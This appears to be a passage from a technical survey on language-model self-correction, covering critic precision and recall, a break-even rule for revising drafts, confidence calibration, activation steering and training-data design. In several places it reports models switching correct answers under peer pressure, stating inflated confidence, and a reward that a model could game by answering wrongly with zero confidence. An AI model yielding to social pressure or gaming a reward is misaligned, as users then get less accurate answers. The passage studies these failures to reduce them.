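A critic can achieve high precision by reporting very few faults. In Tanveer's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B rejected only two answers, both of them wrong, but it missed the other 46 wrong answers and did not improve accuracy. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Google's Gemini Code Assist. They judged 78% of its comments useful, counting suggestions about style and performance, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found only about a third of the defects.

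In some settings, critics may miss faults more often than they report false ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones, in every pairing of models it tested. A single critic can also make both mistakes. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system that attempted ten research problems in mathematics. Its critic rejected every version of one proof that human referees later judged correct apart from minor revisions, and accepted another that the referees rejected.

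To check that its evaluators still reported real faults after the changes, MagicSchool tested them on a second set of 570 severe failures, which the team wrote with help from language models. The evaluators caught all of them. But the set contained only unambiguous cases, so the result is weak evidence about moderate faults. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because their system only informs later product decisions, but say it would not suit a system that moderates live conversations. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that programmers may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

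Giving the critic more evidence or more time can sometimes improve both precision and recall. Trębacz and colleagues found that a code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 proposed fixes to Django, a framework for building websites, at different levels of effort.

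At low effort, Opus accepted 37 of 55 wrong fixes, and at high effort it accepted 25. At each setting, it rejected two of the 35 correct fixes. With so few correct fixes, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Some of the wrong fixes it accepted may also have been adequate, because Shen and colleagues found that 32 of the 55 wrong fixes failed tests that may have required more than the original bug report did. They calculate that if one fix in six were wrong before review, high-effort review would raise the share of accepted fixes that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%.

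## Deciding when a change is worth making

Whether to act on a doubt about a draft depends on how likely the draft is to be right and on what usually happens when the reviser changes something. Suppose the draft is right with probability p. With p in place of the share of right drafts, the net-gain formula gives the expected effect of revising it:

gain from revising = (1 − p)f − pb,

where f is the fix rate and b is the break rate. Revising therefore raises expected accuracy only when (1 − p)f is greater than pb, or equivalently when

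p < f / (f + b).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Stav and colleagues' multiple-choice test, f was 0.196 and b was 0.379, so the break-even confidence is 0.34. Haiku should keep any draft with more than a 34% chance of being right, including many that are probably wrong. A reviser with f = 0.30 and b = 0.05 has a break-even confidence of 0.86, so it should revise many drafts that are probably right.

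The break-even confidence depends only on the ratio of f to b. A reviser that repairs 6% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of right ones also breaks even at 0.86, though it gains only a fifth as much from each revision. So telling a model to be cautious may not change which drafts it should revise. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B three instructions and averaged the results over three tests. Asking the question again gave a fix rate of 29.3% and a break rate of 9.1%. An instruction that stressed confidence lowered these to 14.6% and 3.8%, but raised the break-even confidence only from 0.76 to 0.79. An instruction to look for errors raised the rates to 48.7% and 32.2%, and the break-even confidence fell to 0.60.

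Lee states the same rule for whole sets of questions, where revision helps if the share of right drafts is below the break-even point, f/(f + b). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B had a break-even point of 93.2% and started at 85.9%, so a user's challenge raised its accuracy. OLMo-2 7B had a break-even point of 74.2% and started at 76.6%, so its accuracy fell. These results had to fit the rule because f and b were calculated from the same answers. The rule makes a prediction only when someone applies measured rates to new drafts. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stayed fixed over many rounds, accuracy would approach f/(f + b).

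### Costs of edits and unequal errors

The basic rule treats changes as free and counts a spoiled answer as exactly as bad as a missed repair. Zhang gives a formula that drops both assumptions, although the experiments used only the simple case. For a single draft, let a repair be worth 1, let spoiling a right draft cost λ (lambda), and let each revision cost c on average. Revising is worthwhile when (1 − p)f − λpb − c is greater than zero, or

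p < (f − c) / (f + λb).

| Costs | Break-even, f = 0.196, b = 0.379 | Break-even, f = 0.30, b = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free edits, equal errors | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Each revision costs 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Spoiling costs five times as much | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Both of these | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Free edits, spoiling costs half as much | 0.51 | 0.92 |

If c is as large as f, no draft is worth revising, however doubtful it is.

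The cost c includes the computing needed to produce another answer and the time someone spends reading it. The reading time is often the larger part, and it depends on how much the reviser rewrites. A reviser that rewords sound paragraphs therefore lowers its break-even confidence, even if it never introduces an error.

Spoiling a correct draft can do more harm than failing to fix a wrong one, because people may already rely on the correct draft. For example, a patch that breaks a working payment page stops sales, while a missed fix to an unreleased feature only delays that feature. But if a test suite will catch most new faults before release, spoiling a draft can do less harm than missing a fix, and λ can be well below 1.

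### Why average rates can mislead

The values of f and b are averages, and they may differ between drafts that the model holds with high and low confidence. This invented example has 1,300 drafts in two groups:

| Right before revision | Drafts | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts repaired | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,000 | 9 of 900 | 30 of 100 | +21 |
| 60% | 300 | 45 of 180 | 36 of 120 | −9 |

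Overall, the reviser makes 54 of 1,080 right drafts wrong (5%) and corrects 66 of 220 wrong ones (30%), so its average break-even confidence is 0.86. A rule based on that figure would revise only the second group and end up with nine fewer right answers, while revising only the first group would produce 21 more. The average doesn't show that the reviser almost never makes a right answer wrong in the first group.

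Real models show part of this pattern. In Lee's experiments, Qwen3-4B's confidence in its first answer predicted which correct answers it would abandon with an AUROC of about 0.80, so its break rate was lower for confident answers. It is safer to group drafts by confidence, measure f and b within each group, and revise only the groups where revision helps.

Zhang automated a similar procedure by training small classifiers, called gates, to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. The gates used features such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format. Zhang compared them with never revising and always revising in 82 combinations of model and task. Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of those combinations.

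| Model and task | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Corr2Cause tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The gate was clearly the best policy in the first case and added almost nothing in the second. In the third, it eliminated the whole 27.6-point gain from revision. Zhang also had a selector choose one of the three policies for each combination, and in ten of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy scored lower than the first answers. The gates' good results are tentative because Zhang could not confirm for every result that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the gate.

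### Can a model tell when its draft is right?

The rule needs a value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

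Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a person who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Flash-Lite's probabilities were mostly near 25% or above 80%, so they are of little help in telling a good draft from a doubtful one.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found the same bunching in a stronger model. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. With a break-even confidence of 0.86, the model would keep all 123 answers if it relied on its stated confidence, even though their accuracy as a group was slightly below the break-even point. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or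 more.

Asking the model to judge its answer in a separate step does not reliably help. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on questions about tables, the follow-up "Is your answer correct?" gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. Gemini's initially stated confidence scored 0.81. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly criticise their own confidence, which improved calibration slightly on mathematics but worsened it on factual questions.

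A model's output probabilities are another possible source. Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B's probabilities in their latitude experiment, after scaling them down to correct for overconfidence. The scaled probabilities had an AUROC of 0.88, but the experiment used an easy format with two options.

### Hu's argument about harmful revisions

A system could let the model revise freely and then block harmful changes, instead of deciding in advance which drafts to revise. Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is no easier. If a question has only one right answer, changing a right draft always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong draft cannot spoil a right answer. Among changed answers, identifying the harmful revisions is therefore the same task as identifying the drafts that were right, and any score works equally well for both.

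One of Hu's examples is a question about why an ice cube melts in a person's hand. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the opposite answer when three supposed peers chose it. A filter could block this change only by detecting that the first answer was right.

The argument covers harmful changes completely but useful ones less fully. Hu labels every change to a wrong draft "beneficial", yet on a question with four options the model may replace one wrong answer with another. Even a filter that applied this label perfectly would let those changes through. The argument also holds only when there is a single right answer. A paragraph or program can change and remain correct, so changing a correct draft is not always harmful.

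How much the argument limits a reviser depends on how well the reviser can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this with the best available signal, such as stated confidence or output probabilities, and found AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.89 across six families of open-weight models. In the main experiment, four models answered questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Hu then showed them a summary of peer votes, written to contradict their answers, and had them answer again. The table compares how well the models' signals separated right drafts from wrong ones with how well they separated harmful changes from the rest.

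| Model | ARC: right or wrong draft | ARC: harmful or other change | TruthfulQA: right or wrong draft | TruthfulQA: harmful or other change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, detecting harmful changes was no easier than recognising correct drafts. The exception, Gemma on ARC, rests on only 35 changed answers. The results can differ because the two questions are identical only for changed answers, while Hu measured self-knowledge over all answers.

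Hu then tried several ways to build a better filter:

- A confidence threshold tuned to catch about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones, and did no better than plain confidence.
- A classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.81 to 0.83, no higher than the best self-knowledge scores for the same kind of test.
- A classifier that read the model's written reasons for 452 changes scored 0.46, about the same as guessing.
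- Combining three confidence signals gave an AUROC 0.05 lower on average than the best single signal.
- Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement reached at most 0.71, and going from six samples to 24 made no clear difference.

The result for written reasons is a warning against accepting a change because its explanation is persuasive. The other filters failed only in that they did not exceed the limit, and an imperfect filter can still be valuable. Hu assumes in one calculation that the scores for harmful and beneficial changes follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a filter with an AUROC of 0.64 can block 60% of harmful changes while also blocking 40% of beneficial ones. With 100 of each, the net gain rises from zero to 20 extra right answers, provided every beneficial change is a real repair. With an AUROC of 0.89, the gain is about 60. But when harmful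 changes greatly outnumber beneficial ones, keeping every draft may be better than filtering.

### Steering a model's internal activations

In the last test, Hu tried to increase models' confidence in their right answers through steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs. The pattern was the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. Steering could change how often a model revised, but Hu found no setting that stopped harmful changes and kept beneficial ones. Hu got the same result with a second method of finding the pattern.

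The numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two rates stayed within a point of each other over the main range of strengths, but neither moved by more than about 1.3 points, so steering had little effect. At the greatest strength, the share of right drafts that Qwen2.5-3B changed fell from 96% to about 33%, and the share of wrong drafts it changed fell from 98% to about 68%. That is somewhat selective, and by the break-even rule it could be worthwhile if most drafts were right. Hu rejects steering as a way to limit harmful changes because it also prevents many beneficial ones, and Llama showed no comparable effect.

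Lee provides clearer evidence that the two rates move together. Steering Qwen3-4B cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Lee then applied steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. The classifiers were fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the gain was at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used an answer key instead.

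### How far the argument reaches

The logical part of Hu's argument applies to any model and any question with one right answer, but the measured limit comes from much narrower evidence. Hu tested open-weight models, most with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and did not test the strongest commercial models. Larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, scored between 0.67 and 0.83, with no steady improvement after 7 billion. Nearly all the questions were multiple choice. Two models also answered open-ended mathematics questions, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.85 on GSM8K and 0.58 and 0.62 on a harder set.

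*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared unanimous panels of peers with mixed ones. It found that unanimous wrong peers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers increased beneficial ones. The peers supplied votes and sometimes confidence ratings, but no arguments or evidence, which is closer to social pressure than to an ordinary request for revision.

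Hu's instructions also told the models to give only an answer and a confidence rating, with no reasoning, and Lee's results suggest that this matters. Lee trained a classifier to tell which wrong answers a model would keep, then used it to predict which right answers the model would keep. When replies were cut short, the classifier improved on predictions from confidence alone in all three models tested, which suggests a single general tendency to change answers. When the models had room to finish reasoning, the classifier added nothing. However, Qu, Fu and Hu found that asking models to think step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably reduce harmful changes while preserving beneficial ones.

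### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can make a model's stated confidence more useful, provided the penalty rewards honesty. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

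Changing the stated confidence does not affect the last term, and the first term is smallest when q equals p. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25. A penalty that is lowest on average when q equals p is called a proper scoring rule. Without the squares, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model could lower its expected penalty by overstating its confidence.

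The Brier score is not enough on its own, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add it to a reward for being right:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

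Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q), which also makes it optimal to report confidence honestly. But an honest 50% answer has an expected total reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gets zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They compared it with the same model trained only for correctness. In the table, "new tasks" means the average over six other datasets.

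| | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| New tasks, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| New tasks, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| New tasks, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward produced most of the improvement. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score reached 0.09 without that analysis.

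For a reviser, the gain in AUROC is less impressive than the gain in calibration. An AUROC of 0.69 is still near the bottom of Hu's range, and the ordinary model's output probabilities already reached 0.72, even though they were badly overconfident. Training mostly brought the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, which helps when a reviser uses a fixed threshold such as 0.86.

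Accuracy fell more in later tests. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with the same reward. Average accuracy on mathematics was lower than after training for correctness alone, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On other subjects, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.66.

Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. The model is penalized for any gap between the two confidence figures when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, limiting the Llama model's loss to 2.8 points, and lowered calibration error. AUROC on other subjects rose by at most 0.03. With the extra penalties, the model also no longer does best by stating its exact chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight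 of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. That may offset the usual overconfidence, but a reviser would then need to correct the figure before comparing it with the break-even confidence.

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned models on written critiques instead of using numerical rewards. GPT-4o wrote each critique by comparing a model's reasoning with a reference solution and explaining whether the model's confidence was too high or too low. For Qwen2.5-7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.179 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

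All of these experiments trained models to judge answers they had just produced. A reviser often receives a draft someone else wrote, and the training might not carry over to those drafts. Training may also change f and b, so the break-even confidence should be measured again afterwards.

### What outside evidence adds

Outside evidence can change p, the probability that an answer is right, in ways that more thinking by the same model may not. Suppose 800 of 1,000 programs are right, and a test passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A program that passes has a 95% chance of being right, and one that fails has a 20% chance. The table shows the net gain in right programs if the reviser's rates stay the same.

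| Reviser | Revise all 1,000 | Revise only the 200 that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f = 0.30, b = 0.05 | +20 | +46 |
| f = 0.196, b = 0.379 | −264 | +16 |

With the test, even a reviser with Haiku's rates does more good than harm. The real gain could be larger, because a failed test often shows what needs fixing, which raises f.

This test has an AUROC of about 0.88, close to the best self-knowledge that Hu measured. A model's own confidence would help just as much if it separated right and wrong programs equally well. But developers can improve outside evidence by adding tests or sources, and its errors need not coincide with the model's, so a test can catch a wrong program that the model is sure is right.

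More opinions from similar models may not have this advantage. In Hu's simulated discussions, groups that began mostly wrong usually settled on a wrong answer, and increasing the group from six to 24 models made no difference. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one. Hu recommends adding an independent check, such as a search tool or a program that verifies the answer, but did not test one in these experiments.

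## Building training data that includes unchanged answers

The obvious way to collect training examples for a reviser is to gather wrong drafts, have a model revise them and save only the revisions that turn out right. This filters out failed repairs, but every remaining example changes the answer, so the data includes no cases in which the draft should be left unchanged.

Fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its examples. Suppose the examples keep every right draft and change every wrong one, and a share s of them are kept drafts. Suppose also that some feature, such as a calculation that checks out, is L times as common in right drafts as in wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits the data perfectly keeps a draft with that feature at odds of

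s / (1 − s) × L.

| Share of examples that keep the draft | Chance of keeping, uninformative feature (L = 1) | Chance of keeping, reassuring feature (L = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The feature makes no difference in the top and bottom rows. When a data set contains only repairs or only kept drafts, the model can fit it without learning to tell right drafts from wrong ones. Earlier training still affects real models, so their behaviour is usually less extreme.

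*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) alternates ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with revision practice that uses only wrong answers. The model answers each problem 12 times, and if roughly a third to two-thirds of the answers are right, the wrong ones go into an "error pool". Every five training steps, the model is given drafts from the pool and told that it "failed to generate the correct answer". It must analyse the mistake and solve the problem again, and training reinforces the analysis if the new answer is right.

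Every problem in the pool came with at least four right answers, which could have served as drafts to keep, but the correction stage doesn't use them. The larger of two models corrected 15% of the pool's drafts at first and 32% at its peak. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 74.6% to 77.8%, compared with 76.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The recipe therefore works for answering new problems, which is what those tests measure. But the pool can't be used to measure the break rate because it contains no right drafts, and the prompt removes any need for the model to check whether a draft is wrong.

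### Adding right answers to the examples

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of adding correct drafts to the training data. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to revise its own solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model is now several generations old, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it changes the training data while using the same starting model.

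The researchers built the data in two ways. For STaR, the model revised its own solutions over three rounds, and the researchers saved the cases in which a wrong solution became right. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem and presented the right one as a revision. They also trained another version of each model with added pairs in which both solutions were right. The table gives the results on 500 test problems, with break and fix rates calculated from the published figures.

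| Training data | Right at first | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Right after revision | Break rate | Fix rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 41.4% | 30% | 10% |
| STaR, repairs only | 55.4% | 19.6% | 5.4% | 41.2% | 35% | 12% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 54.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Pair-SFT, repairs only | 52.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 54.2% | 7% | 11% |
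| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on STaR's repairs raised right-to-wrong changes from 15.8% to 19.6% of all problems. The rise could be chance, but the training clearly did not fix the fault. Adding right-to-right pairs cut these changes to 2.2%, a drop far too large to be chance. It also halved the number of repairs, and the final gain from revision was only two problems out of 500.

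Pair-SFT suggests that training only on repairs does not always make a model too likely to change correct answers. Its training data included no right-to-right pairs, yet it turned correct answers into wrong ones on only 3.6% of problems. Its net gain of 1.8 points was the largest of the four trained models, though still small enough to be due to chance. Training on separately written solutions may have resembled ordinary practice at solving problems, so the model mostly repeated its usual answer. Kumar and colleagues found that its edits were fairly conservative.

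Adding right-to-right pairs to Pair-SFT produced a model whose revisions never changed whether an answer was right. This is collapse to no change, a training failure in which the reviser returns almost every draft unchanged. Accuracy after revision rose from the original model's 41.4% to 55.0%, but the trained model's first drafts already scored 55.0%, so the revision step contributed nothing to the 13.6-point gain.

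Copying is an easy way to fit such data. A right draft and its right revision have the same answer and often much of the same wording, and many repairs also keep most of the draft, so a model can predict most of the target words by copying, even if it misses the few that matter. The NVIDIA editor learned a milder version of this habit from human edits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only on conversations in which a right answer stayed right, and this also removed nearly all repairs.

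Drafts in a fixed data set can also become outdated. As training changes a model's mistakes, it may end up having practised correcting errors it no longer makes, a mismatch called distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues found that the Pair-SFT model became better at correcting the original model's drafts, including those for problems outside its training data, but worse at correcting new drafts it wrote itself.

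A test on code with Gemini 1.0 Pro gave a similar result. After Pair-SFT, the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair rose from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when Gemini revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. That difference is only three programs, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the improvement in repairing another model's programs did not visibly carry over to Gemini's own. Fresh drafts from the current model can fix distribution shift but don't prevent collapse, and Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to address both.

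### Confirming a right draft and stopping

Han and colleagues built a data set to teach a model when to stop as well as how to repair a solution. They sampled solutions to harder competition problems from several models and paired each problem with both right and wrong solutions. Teacher models wrote a critique of each solution, ending in T if the solution was right or F if it was wrong, and the researchers discarded critiques with mistaken verdicts. To repair a wrong solution, a teacher first tried local edits and wrote a new solution only if those failed. The researchers kept only repairs that reached the right answer.

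In one example, a sawmill operator wants to cut timbers of 48, 72 and 40 feet into logs of equal length, as long as possible, with no waste. The critique confirms the draft answer of 8 feet, and the example ends without a revision. In another, people numbered 100 and 1000 in a line must swap places through exchanges between neighbours. The draft answer is 900 exchanges. The critique notes that this counts only one person's movement, and the revised answer is 1,799.

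A language model ends its reply by producing an end-of-sequence token. In a method they call dynamic termination supervision, Han and colleagues placed this token immediately after critiques that confirm the answer, so fine-tuning makes the model more likely to stop once it has judged its answer right. When the critique finds an error, the training example continues with a revision.

In these examples the model writes the draft, the critique and any revision as one continuous reply, so ordinary fine-tuning would also train it to write the wrong drafts. Han and colleagues prevent this by masking the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

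loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(word t | the problem and all earlier words).

The mask mₜ is 0 for each word of a wrong draft and 1 for every other word of the reply. The model still sees the wrong draft when it learns to write the critique and revision, but training does not make the draft more probable.

The control over stopping and the mask both helped Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the three models. Without the control, it often ended its reasoning too early and did much worse on hard tests. Without the mask, it did worse on every test in the comparison.

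Even with both, fine-tuning alone had mixed effects on accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over eight tests rose from 24.7% to 29.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 43.6% to 39.2% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 34.1% to 26.5%. About two-thirds of Qwen2.5-3B's loss came from ARC, the school science test, where its score fell from 69% to 30%. Drafts from other models may have contributed to these losses, though Han and colleagues did not test that.

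Qwen2.5-7B did get better at judging its own answers, with its average share of correct verdicts on mathematics tests rising from 56% to 72%. The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to calculate how often it confirmed right answers and how often it confirmed wrong ones.

| Test | Right answers confirmed, before → after | Wrong answers confirmed, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
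| MATH500 | 93% → 99% | 72% → 76% |
| Olympiad problems | 96% → 99% | 70% → 76% |
| AMC | 93% → 78% | 65% → 37% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% → 74% | 54% → 31% |

The two rates moved in the same direction on every test. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to confirm its answers on MATH500 and the Olympiad problems, and less likely to on AMC and AIME, two competitions for school students. The gap between the rates widened much only on AMC, from 28 to 41 points. The examples therefore changed how often the model confirmed an answer more than they improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning later raised all three models above their starting accuracy.

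### The share of unchanged examples

Han and colleagues fine-tuned on about 7,000 examples but don't report how many of those confirmed a correct draft. No experiment appears to have varied the share of unchanged examples and measured how often the model then breaks correct answers and fixes wrong ones.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the closest experiment. Researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B off topic by altering its internal activations, to see whether it would notice and start again. They fine-tuned it on mixtures containing 10% to 90% self-correction examples, with normal responses making up the rest. As the share of corrections rose, the model tried again more often, but the share of those attempts that improved the response stayed flat. This fits the odds formula, in which the mix changes how often a model acts but adds no new skill.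 However, the result may not carry over exactly, because the normal responses were not drafts that a reviser had checked and kept.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that training on more corrections makes a model better at fixing mistakes. In a small pilot, researchers replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of a model's normal training updates with updates on verified corrections. The more corrections the model saw, the better it predicted the wording of new ones. But when they had to continue from a mistake, all three versions scored lower on average than the model with normal training. The original model was already right on 86% to 92% of the test questions, which left little room for improvement.

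Training data can also contain too few corrections. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines models that fix an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own. Fine-tuning on examples of errors followed by corrections reduced this "blind spot" by 76%.

A sensible starting point is to match the share of unchanged examples to the share of drafts expected to be right in use, but more may be needed because changes can spoil right answers. Suppose any change to a right answer makes it wrong, and 30% of changes to wrong answers correct them. Changing a draft then improves accuracy on average only if the draft has less than a 23% chance of being right (0.3/1.3). A reviser that was trained on the matching mix and picks the likelier of keeping and changing would change every draft with less than a 50% chance of being right. Counting each unchanged example about 3.3 times (1/0.3)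 during training would lower the cut-off to 23%, if the model learned the data perfectly.

Filtering can unintentionally change the share of examples that start from a right draft. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur et al., 2026) began with about 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong drafts, generated three revisions of each, and kept 6,000 examples whose revised answer was right. Restating a right solution is usually easier than repairing a wrong one, so right drafts probably made up more than half of the final set. It's safer to set the share after filtering.

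### Which drafts to include

If a reviser will correct its own work, its training drafts should come from the current version of the model. *REVES* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) compared collecting new drafts in every round of training with collecting them only once. Collecting once gave substantially worse results, because the model stopped making the old mistakes and had little left to learn from them. Three rounds took about 30 hours, including nine hours of data collection.

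A model that will revise other people's work should ideally train on drafts from those people or a close substitute. Some skill can transfer without such drafts, since Pair-SFT trained Gemini only on its own programs and still made it better at repairing another model's. A model that will revise both its own work and others' may benefit from a mixture of drafts, but none of these experiments tested one.

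*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that using a data set's original solutions as target replies disrupted Qwen3-4B's usual way of reasoning and made it less accurate. The researchers instead trained it on correct answers sampled from the model itself. To teach it to judge its work, they used a mix of its correct and incorrect answers.

Including right and wrong drafts of the same problem, as Han and colleagues did, keeps a model from using the problem's difficulty to decide whether to change an answer. If each problem has only one draft, right drafts tend to belong to easy problems and wrong drafts to hard ones, so a model could learn to decide without reading the drafts closely. The data from He and colleagues may have this problem because they began with one draft per question. Pairing right and wrong drafts plausibly helps, but no experiment here isolates its effect.

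Near-misses are wrong drafts that are close to right, and they should force a reviser to look for the error instead of rejecting anything that seems poor. Liu and colleagues use a looser definition. They let the model revise an answer until it is right, for up to eight attempts. They discard runs that never succeed and runs in which the first answer is right, and save the wrong answers from the rest. The model can recover from these answers, but they may not be close to right.

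The worked example rotates a point in the complex plane. The model answers −9 + 2i, repeats that answer after being told it is wrong, and then reaches the correct 1 − 12i. Both wrong attempts belong to a run that ends in the correct answer, though the second made no progress. Discarding runs with a correct first answer also removes the most natural source of drafts that the model should leave unchanged.

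### Wording that does not give away the answer

The prompt should be the same for right and wrong drafts. If it includes a statement that the draft is wrong, the model can learn to rely on that statement instead of checking the draft. Kumar and colleagues wrote in their prompt that there "might be an error" and asked the model to correct the error, "if any". The model must still decide whether there is an error, though the wording hints at one.

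The training examples from He and colleagues tell the model whether the draft is right. A right draft is followed by a phrase about rephrasing the solution, and a wrong one by a phrase about starting over. In part of the training, the model writes the draft, the phrase and the revision itself, so it gets some practice at choosing the right phrase. But when the researchers measured its revision skill, they told it whether each draft was right. The gain from revising rose from 1.1 to 5.0 points on that test, which is no evidence that the model can recognise a right draft. The examples also reword right drafts, so they don't teach the model to leave an answer unchanged.

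Liu and colleagues use separate prompts for revising and judging. In the revision prompts, they tell the model that the previous answer is incorrect. In the verification prompts, they ask whether an answer is right, without giving any hint. The table shows what each kind of prompt added for Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The model could make up to four attempts, and the researchers used either an answer key or the model's own confidence to choose which answer counted.

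| Training | First answer | With answer key | With own confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.4% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| With verification prompts | 6.3% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| With revision prompts | 7.9% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| With both | 9.5% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
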